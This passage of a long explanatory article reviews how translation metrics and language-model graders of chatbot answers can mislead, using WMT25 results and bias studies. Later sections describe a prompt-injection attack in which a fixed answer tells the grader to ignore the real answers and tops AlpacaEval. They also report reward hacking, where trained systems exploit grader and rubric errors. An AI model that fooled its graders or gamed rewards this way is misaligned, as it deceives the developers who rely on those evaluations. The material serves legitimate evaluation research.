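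Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed because the director was ill." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, three possible translations get these scores:

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because the director was sick, the meeting was delayed. | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 43 |
| The meeting was postponed because the director was late. | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 86 |
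| The meeting was postponed. | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 29 |

The first translation is correct but scores half as much as the second, which gives the wrong reason. The third would score 100 without the brevity penalty, because every string in it matches. A freer translation, such as "They delayed it since their boss had fallen sick," would score 0.

Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of these accidents, but good translations can still get very low scores. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), experts checked translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. They gave ChatGPT's version of one passage 95.7 out of 100, while its BLEU score was 9.1.

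A related metric, chrF, counts matching strings of characters instead of words, so a different word ending lowers the score less. It still doesn't account for synonyms such as "ill" and "sick".

### Learned metrics and model graders

COMET uses a neural network to convert the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then uses these numbers to predict the score people would give the translation. Its developers trained the 2022 version mainly on human ratings from 2017 to 2019. A variant called COMETKiwi works without a reference.

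Google's MetricX also learns from ratings. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built the latest version from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it first on overall ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, and then on a mixture of those ratings and scores derived from professional translators' error annotations. They added artificial bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because ordinary rating data contains too few of them. The model's input also includes the names of the source and target languages, with the dialect where it matters.

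GEMBA is a model grader that lists the errors in a translation or scores it, without any training on ratings. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead had graders compare two translations separately on faithfulness, fluency and style. COMETKiwi ranked one of the six translation systems at the top, but the *FiRE* grader ranked it second to last on faithfulness. Because both methods are automatic, the disagreement doesn't establish which was right, but it shows how a single score can hide a possible weakness.

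### The yearly WMT tests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests both translation systems and metrics every year. Human annotators judge the systems' translations, and the organizers then check how well each metric reproduces those judgments. The 2025 human evaluation covered 16 language pairs, with about 18 systems in each. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe two annotation methods:

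- **Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM):** professional translators mark each error and its category and severity. A formula turns the marks into a score, generally subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.
- **Error Span Annotation (ESA):** annotators mark minor and major errors, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score more reliable.

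Annotators used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the other 14. The ESA annotators included professional translators, linguists, students and paid bilingual crowd workers.

### How a high correlation can mislead

Translation researchers traditionally judged metrics by Pearson correlation, which a few extreme values can dominate. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, cite Mathur and colleagues (2020) for this problem in translation, where a few very bad systems can create most of a high correlation. The following invented scores show how:

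| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 71 |
| B | 83 | 68 |
| C | 82 | 72 |
| D | 81 | 68 |
| E | 80 | 71 |
| F | 40 | 40 |

Among the five good systems, the correlation is exactly 0. The metric puts four of their ten pairs in the right order and four in the wrong order, and it ties the other two. Adding system F raises the correlation to 0.99 but doesn't help a developer choose between A and E. Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores how far F lies below the others, is 0.44 across all six systems.

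The Galen study shows a similar effect with real translations. Zainaldin and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate ten passages from each of two works. At least two experts reviewed each translation without knowing which model had produced it, and agreed on a list of errors. Each translation's score was 100 minus its penalty points per 100 words, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

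The first work, a theoretical treatise, was easy for the models. Their 30 translations averaged 95.2, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Translations of the second, a collection of drug recipes, averaged 79.9, with a standard deviation of 26.2, mainly because all three models failed badly on two passages full of rare names for minerals and plants. The table shows each metric's Pearson correlation with the experts' scores. BERTScore, which is not trained on ratings, matches words in the translation to words of similar meaning in the reference.

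| Metric | Treatise | Drug recipes | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| COMET | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| BLEU | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Someone who saw only the last column might use BERTScore to choose the best of several good translations, but the treatise results don't support that use. The two disastrous passages don't fully explain BERTScore's correlation with human judgment, since its rank correlation on the recipes was still 0.71. The treatise results are also imprecise, because with 30 translations a measured correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true one as high as about 0.27. The noise ceiling is also lower where quality varies so little.

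A correlation also doesn't show whether a metric's scores would reveal a disastrous translation. The experts gave 0 to ChatGPT's translation of one recipe passage, which contained 13 critical errors. Its COMET score was 73.3, not far below the treatise's average of 80.1.

### Good at ranking systems, poor on single passages

WMT now evaluates metrics using pairwise comparisons. At the system level, it uses soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric matches human scores in the strength of evidence that one system is better than another. A significance test on each set of scores gives a p-value, and the metric's score for the pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If the human scores give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.10, the metric scores 0.92 on that pair. An uninformative metric scores near 0.5 overall.

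At the item level, WMT compares translations of the same passage. The metric has to match the annotator on which one is better, or on whether they are equally good. Lavie and colleagues report these averages for the 14 language pairs with references:

| Metric | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (model grader) | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 (model grader) | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
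| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The grader that ranked systems best was therefore worse than BLEU at comparing translations of a single passage. The control gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right only when the annotator's scores tie, which happened in about 19% of comparisons. Graders that use few distinct scores also produce many ties, which may partly explain their poor results.

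Much of the gap between the two levels arises because random errors cancel out in an average, but how reliably the average ranks two systems depends on how far apart they are. Suppose system A is 3 points better than system B on every passage, and the metric's score for each translation is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single passage, A gets the higher score only 54% of the time. Over 400 passages, A has the higher average 98% of the time. If A is only 1 point better, this falls to 76%.

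Annotators' errors also lower the item-level figures, because WMT compared the metrics with one annotator's score per passage. On passages that every annotator scored, the correlation between annotators was 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. It reached 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where the translations ranged from good to useless. A wide range of quality can make human agreement look better too.

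### How large a difference has to be

Since small differences are easy to get wrong, users need to know how large a difference in a metric's scores must be to matter. Lavie and colleagues fitted a curve to the system pairs in the same 14 language pairs to estimate the score difference at which people are 80% likely to find a significant difference. The thresholds were 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 2.9 for MetricX-25, 6.1 for GPT-4.1 and 0.017 for COMET, which uses a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

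A difference of only 0.87 BLEU points was 80% likely to be statistically significant on BLEU itself. A gain of 1.5 points can therefore reliably indicate greater word overlap without being good evidence that people would prefer the new system. In the Microsoft study, when BLEU contradicted a significant human preference, the BLEU difference was typically about 1.5 points. The WMT thresholds are averages over many languages, and the organizers warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

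### WMT25: the automatic ranking and the human one

In August 2025, the WMT organizers released an automatic ranking to help participants write their papers (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). For most languages, they combined five metrics: two GEMBA graders, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Cohere's Command A, and the learned metrics MetricX-24, XCOMET and COMETKiwi. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that these metrics were reliable, they used only a version of chrF.

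Shy-hunyuan-MT, an open system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. In the human ranking that replaced it in November, the system was in the top group of machine systems for only three pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. For English to Japanese, Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from first to a group that people rated well below the leaders.

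The largest reversal was in Egyptian Arabic:

| System | Automatic place (of 37) | GPT-4.1 grader | XCOMET | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 75.0 | 0.388 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2 | 73.3 | 0.337 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 3 | 73.9 | 0.328 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 84.5 | 0.267 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 84.1 | 0.265 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 15 | 80.0 | 0.238 | 74.0 |

Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that metrics can easily miss if the target language isn't specified. The GEMBA instructions specified it, and the GPT-4.1 grader ranked the three systems that people preferred above the other three. Model graders can favor their own output, but this one scored Gemini slightly above GPT-4.1. However, it gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 points for translations that people considered almost worthless, and the three learned metrics outweighed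 its ranking.

The dialect problem does not explain the drop in other languages. The final WMT25 report by Kocmi and colleagues suggests a possible reason, which is that Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used XCOMET and a GEMBA grader as training signals. Other systems that fell had also used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations. The metrics overstated how good Shy-hunyuan-MT was, but it still came second for Russian and Czech, and it was the best in 10 language pairs among systems limited to public training data and 20 billion parameters.

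The organizers had anticipated this problem and combined several metrics to reduce it. In the preliminary report, Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this approach: learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and participants may also have trained on the graders. Speech researchers had the same problem when they checked PESQ against composite metrics that included PESQ.

Lavie and colleagues tested the effect of such tuning by recalculating the system-level results without systems likely to have been tuned on metrics. COMET's accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU's stayed at 0.77 and GPT-4.1's fell slightly. The remaining systems, mostly general language models and public translation services, may differ from the excluded ones in other ways. Still, BLEU's apparent advantage over COMET disappeared, which suggests that BLEU had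 done better largely because developers no longer train systems on it. The organizers advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

BLEU also depends heavily on the quality of the reference. In language pairs where annotators ranked the professional reference below many machine translations, BLEU's system-level accuracy was 0.15 lower than in pairs where they ranked it first. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, which used no reference, differed by only 0.03.

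The automatic ranking also decided which systems people evaluated. The organizers chose the eight highest-ranked systems that met the limits on data and size, then filled the remaining places with the next highest-ranked systems, whether or not they met those limits. For Egyptian Arabic, Command A ranked fifteenth automatically but second among the machines in the human evaluation, so a smaller human evaluation might have missed it. Systems below the cutoff kept their automatic rank as the official result, and nobody knows whether people would have preferred some of them.

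### Catching useless translations

A metric that cannot rank good translations might still be useful for blocking very bad ones. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could detect passages that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of bad passages that a metric flagged with the share of flagged passages that were bad. They used the human scores to choose the best cutoff for each metric, which a user without such scores could not do.

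For Serbian, where some systems used Latin script instead of the requested Cyrillic, the second annotator reached an F1 of 86% and the best metric reached 74%. For Bhojpuri, the figures were 78% and 67%. For Egyptian Arabic, they were 98% and 84%, but the control without access to the translation reached 76%, because so many passages were bad that flagging almost all of them worked fairly well. MetricX-25, whose input included the name of the dialect, reached only 77%.

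In Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, the best metrics did about as well as the second annotator or better. For Icelandic, GPT-4.1 reached 54% and the annotator 46%. These cases were difficult for both the metrics and the annotator, and F1 scores for Russian were no higher than 16%.

### The limits of the annotators

The human ranking that corrected WMT's automatic one was also flawed. A researcher who examined the Serbian annotations found that annotators had left some nonexistent words unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. They also disagreed about translations in Latin script, scoring them anywhere from 10 to 90. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions. According to Kocmi and colleagues' final report, Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation stayed near the top by most measures, but two other highly ranked systems appeared overrated.

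Apple researchers Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured such disagreement more systematically in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, using WMT data from 2023 in which three professional annotators had independently marked each passage. Krippendorff's alpha for the scores was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. When two people marked errors in the same passage, the F1 for overlapping marks was only 0.51.

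The researchers then replaced each person in turn with a model grader and recalculated the agreement. People generally agreed with one another more than with the graders, although Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them on overall scores for Chinese to English. The gap was widest for minor errors, where F1 was 0.33 between people and 0.17 between people and Gemini, compared with 0.45 and 0.43 for major errors. As translation systems improve, minor errors increasingly determine which system is best, so the most important comparisons now depend on the errors that both people and graders judge least reliably.

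Annotators with more expertise find more errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists annotate 600 English-to-Russian translations, with two translations of each of 300 passages. They used two of the linguists as the standard and compared the third linguist, other annotators and several graders with them. The other annotators included "assessors", who are Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation. The graders included the researchers' own, ORBIT, which combines the error lists of three language models.

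| Annotator or grader | Experts' errors found | Marks matching an expert's | F1 | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| Assessors, comparing side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8% | 68.0% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6% | 42.7% |
| GEMBA, using GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 43.0% | 31.3% | 58.7% |
| ORBIT | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% | 69.3% |

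The WMT annotators missed most of what the experts marked. The two groups had different instructions, and the experts also recorded negligible errors, but even among serious errors the WMT annotators found only 26.6%, compared with 65.3% for the third expert. Metrics that WMT tests against such annotations may lose credit for finding real errors. Prediction-powered estimates, which use a small human sample to correct many automatic scores, would inherit the annotators' mistakes.

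ORBIT found errors better than the third expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost, but it was 6 percentage points worse at choosing the better translation. Popov and colleagues developed ORBIT by comparing designs on these same translations, which may make its results look better than they should, though several design choices carried over to five other language directions. ORBIT could already replace an expert who lists errors for an editor to check, but an expert was still more accurate at choosing between two good translations.

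## Chatbot answers: model graders against human preferences

An open-ended question to a chatbot has no single correct answer, so developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. Since 2023 they have often used a language model to make this choice instead. As in translation, such a grader can rank systems more accurately than it judges single answers. Developers also train chatbots on the graders' judgments, which optimizes the chatbots to score well with those graders.

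### How a grader compares two answers

Software fills a template for the model grader with instructions, the user's question and the two answers, labeled A and B. The instructions describe what makes an answer good and ask for a verdict, such as "A," "B" or "tie," sometimes after an explanation. Because the verdict can depend on which answer comes first, the software either randomizes the order or asks twice with the answers swapped. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as the winner only if the grader preferred it in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie.

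Researchers then combine the verdicts into a score for each chatbot. The benchmark AlpacaEval compares every chatbot with the same baseline, a version of GPT-4, on 805 instructions. For each instruction, the grader gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average is the chatbot's win rate. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would give a win rate of 60%. When researchers compare many chatbots with one another, they can use the Elo system or the Bradley-Terry model to convert wins and losses into ratings.

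A grader can also score each answer alone, for instance from 1 to 10. With many chatbots, this takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots.

### MT-Bench: the result that made graders popular

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, math and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. They gathered about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. The table shows how often two judges agreed on answers to the initial questions.

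| Judges compared | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4's verdicts therefore matched a person's about as often as another person's did. But removing ties discarded 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Under the strict rule, the discarded comparisons included every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed, so the 85% figure excludes many of the hardest cases.

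The agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were similar in quality and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. Matching one person's vote as often as another person does is a lower standard than matching a panel's majority.

### Better at correctness, little better at preferences

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer graders on the MT-Bench votes. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to this correction, though part of it probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and kappa appears to include. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With ties as a third equally common label, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement,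 about what GPT-4 achieved in 2023 with ties included.

Graders have improved much more at recognizing correct answers than at matching human preferences. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests them on difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively right, and a grader based on GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. In tests by Norman and colleagues with a different setup, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%. On MT-Bench, the same two models scored 83.2% and 84.8%. Two people agreed on 81% of the MT-Bench pairs without ties, so there may have been little room to improve.

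Current graders can still disagree with people in systematic ways. *DSArena* (2026) compares AI agents that analyze data and write reports. On 500 comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each agreed with users' votes 66% to 67% of the time. The graders gave more weight than users did to statistical justification and less to visual clarity. These disagreements did not cancel out, and the graders' rankings of the agents only loosely matched the users' ranking. The graders were therefore poor substitutes for users' preferences, but they were not necessarily wrong, because users may overlook a statistical error in an attractive report.

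### Order

To test for order effects, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed graders the two answers, which were usually similar, in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and favored whichever answer came first in 30%. An early version of Claude was consistent in only 24% and favored the first answer in 75%.

Recent estimates of order bias in model graders vary widely. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four graders compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the graders had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% of pairs for the most consistent grader and 53% for the least. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no order bias in five models, but that test used identical answers and allowed ties, so a grader only had to recognize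 that the answers were the same to avoid showing bias.

Order effects can also cancel out in an average. If swapping the answers changes 30% of a grader's verdicts, but half of these cases favor the first answer and half the second, the grader will show no overall preference for either position. The favored position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders only once.

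Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had repeat reliability above 0.95, but the share of wins for the first position differed from 50% by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, respectively.

Swapping the answers shows which verdicts depend on their order, and those verdicts deserve little trust. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order matched the correct answer 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while stable verdicts matched it 60% to 69% of the time. Calling the unstable cases ties turns some false rankings into false ties, which the ITU's method for video metrics treats as less serious errors. Randomizing the order takes less computation and keeps order from favoring one chatbot on average, but it leaves single verdicts unreliable.

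### Length and the AlpacaEval correction

In another MT-Bench experiment, researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.

Newer graders differ in how much they favor longer answers. Soumik tested them on 50 pairs of answers that should have tied, although one was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama 3.3, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, including for Llama and Gemini. Their test used ordinary answers, which also differ in quality, so Soumik's test, though small, measures the effect of padding more directly.

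On AlpacaEval, developers could exploit length just by changing a chatbot's instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the grader's verdicts:

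probability of preferring the chatbot = logistic(M + L × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation) + D),

where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). M is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, and L measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this chatbot. The tanh function levels off, so after a certain point extra length adds little.

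The corrected win rate is the average of the probabilities calculated with the length difference set to zero. Suppose M and D are both 0, L is 0.8, and the chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which gives a win rate of 65%. With the length difference set to zero, the win rate is 50%.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and a fine-tuned Mistral system whose answers were nearly twice as long. Claude 3 Opus had trailed 29.0% to 34.9%, but after the correction it led 40.4% to 30.0%. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

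The corrected scores still depended somewhat on length. An older GPT-4's score rose from 21.6% to 33.8% when it gave more detail, nearly as wide a range as before the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved another model's corrected score between 23% and 29%. Part of such a change may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information, but the regression cannot separate useful information from padding. It estimates how the chatbots would compare at equal length and does not correct other biases, such as a preference for lists.

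Developers could also game the length correction. As a test, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. The shortened answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the poor results to length. Limiting the size of the length term L reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### Style

Soumik also compared answers formatted in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists, with plain-prose answers that had the same content. The bias toward Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

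The graders' preference for Markdown would be valid if people shared it, as they might if they find formatted text easier to read. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five graders. With so few pairs, 73% may not differ from people's real preference, but 97% almost certainly does. A developer could therefore gain points from many graders by adding headings and bullet points.

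### The grader's own answers and related models

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish that models are biased toward their own answers.

Self-preference is hard to measure because some graders give higher scores overall. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4, while a GPT-4 grader gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave three other models higher win rates than the GPT-4 grader did, by about 7 percentage points on average. Subtracting this leaves about 6 points that could be self-preference. The two graders still ranked the models in the same order.

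Another difficulty is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this in medical evaluation by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also controls for questions too hard for the grader. It tests whether a grader chooses its own wrong answer more often than an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

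Using a different model from the same company as the grader may not eliminate self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which graders favored models from their own family, even after adjusting for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that writing style and training data both affect self-preference, so the bias may partly be a preference for familiar writing.

### A fixed answer that beat real chatbots

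These biases favor chatbots that at least answer the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model," a program that returns the same text to every question. People would never prefer such an answer. Simple persuasive texts, containing self-praise or a request for a high rating, won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval.

The researchers then wrote a text that imitated the structure of the grader's template. It told the grader to ignore the real answers and supplied a fake question with two empty answers. The grader, a 2023 version of GPT-4, apparently mistook the fake comparison for the real one. The text also exploited the grader's preference for the first answer, and it worked whichever order the answers were in. Finally, the researchers used an automatic search to find a string of characters that made the text more effective. They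 ran the search on public instructions, so they didn't need the benchmark's questions.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified chatbot at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate was 76.9%, and the length correction raised it further because the model's output was short. Like the loud click that raised PESQ scores, the attack worked by disrupting the measurement. Anyone who read the output would notice it, and a benchmark could reject a chatbot that always gives the same answer. The researchers warn that a less obvious version might be possible.

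### When the score rises and quality falls

A system can also find a grader's errors without anyone planning an attack. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate its choices, then optimized a language model to score well on a proxy.

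They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α reflects the initial benefit of optimization, and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It is back to 0 when d is 5. For reinforcement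 learning, the formula is d × (α − β × log d).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak.

Random errors alone may not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would favor some answers that scored too high by chance, but true quality would still rise. The fall means that the noise had a different form or that optimization found answers on which the proxy was systematically wrong. Because the gold standard was also a model, the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's, not where human ratings would peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods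 that don't use a separate reward model.

### Training against written criteria

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question that a model grader checks one by one. Yang, Guo and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a different set of questions with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

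The scores from both graders rose at first. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, Claude's scores fell about 22 percentage points from their peak. A stricter grader would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone would not make its scores fall while the other grader's rose.

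The researchers reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the system could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On the science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a more accurate training grader also helps. Three stronger models checked criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

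But even an accurate grader can only check what the rubric contains. Strong models preferred the system trained with GPT-OSS-120B when they compared answers using the rubric, but they preferred the version from before this training when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. No people judged these final comparisons, but both experiments suggest that developers should decide when to stop training by using a measure that the system isn't trained on.

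### The case for model graders

Model graders save time and money. A new chatbot can take weeks or months to collect enough votes on Chatbot Arena. Soumik found that comparing two answers in both orders cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4.

Model graders are also more consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), repeating the same comparisons with fixed settings changed about 3% of one grader's verdicts, and the same chatbot won overall in all ten repetitions. The two chatbots clearly differed in quality, though, so the result might have been less stable with closer competitors.

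Better instructions can improve a model grader's agreement with people. Soumik combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair of answers in both orders. With ties included, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve significantly.

A few human ratings can also improve automatic metrics. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 100 human ratings to choose and weight automatic criteria. For product descriptions, this raised the item-level correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) from 0.27 to 0.38 with one model and from 0.16 to 0.33 with another. The gains were smaller for chatbot helpfulness, from 0.33 to 0.34 and from 0.26 to 0.32.

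Developers need to test a tuned grading prompt on new examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt tuned on 15 software directories reached 80% agreement with human labels, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 software repositories.

Defenders also point out that people disagree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a grader of written arguments agreed with the majority of a human panel 72% of the time, while two people agreed only 56% of the time. This comparison flatters the grader, because a majority is less noisy than one person's choice. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same effect in software tasks, where combining the labels of people who disagreed often made graders appear to match or surpass people. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also includes a fairer test, which removes one person at a time and compares that person and the grader with the rest. The grader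 did at least as well as the person 84% of the time. (Such replacement tests have their own statistical requirements.)

### Panels whose members share errors

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed combining the verdicts of several different models. If their errors were independent, most would be outvoted. Nine independent graders that were each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. But graders often make the same mistakes, and this reduces the information in their votes. A common estimate is

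effective number of graders = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine graders from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent graders. The panel of nine matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single grader matched it on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

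This task is simpler than judging chatbot answers, but Kohli also found an effective number of 2.0 on pairs of chatbot answers. Panels can still be useful, because a developer without human labels doesn't know which grader is best, and a panel can beat the average single grader, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* compared them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the most accurate graders shared more of their errors. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench.

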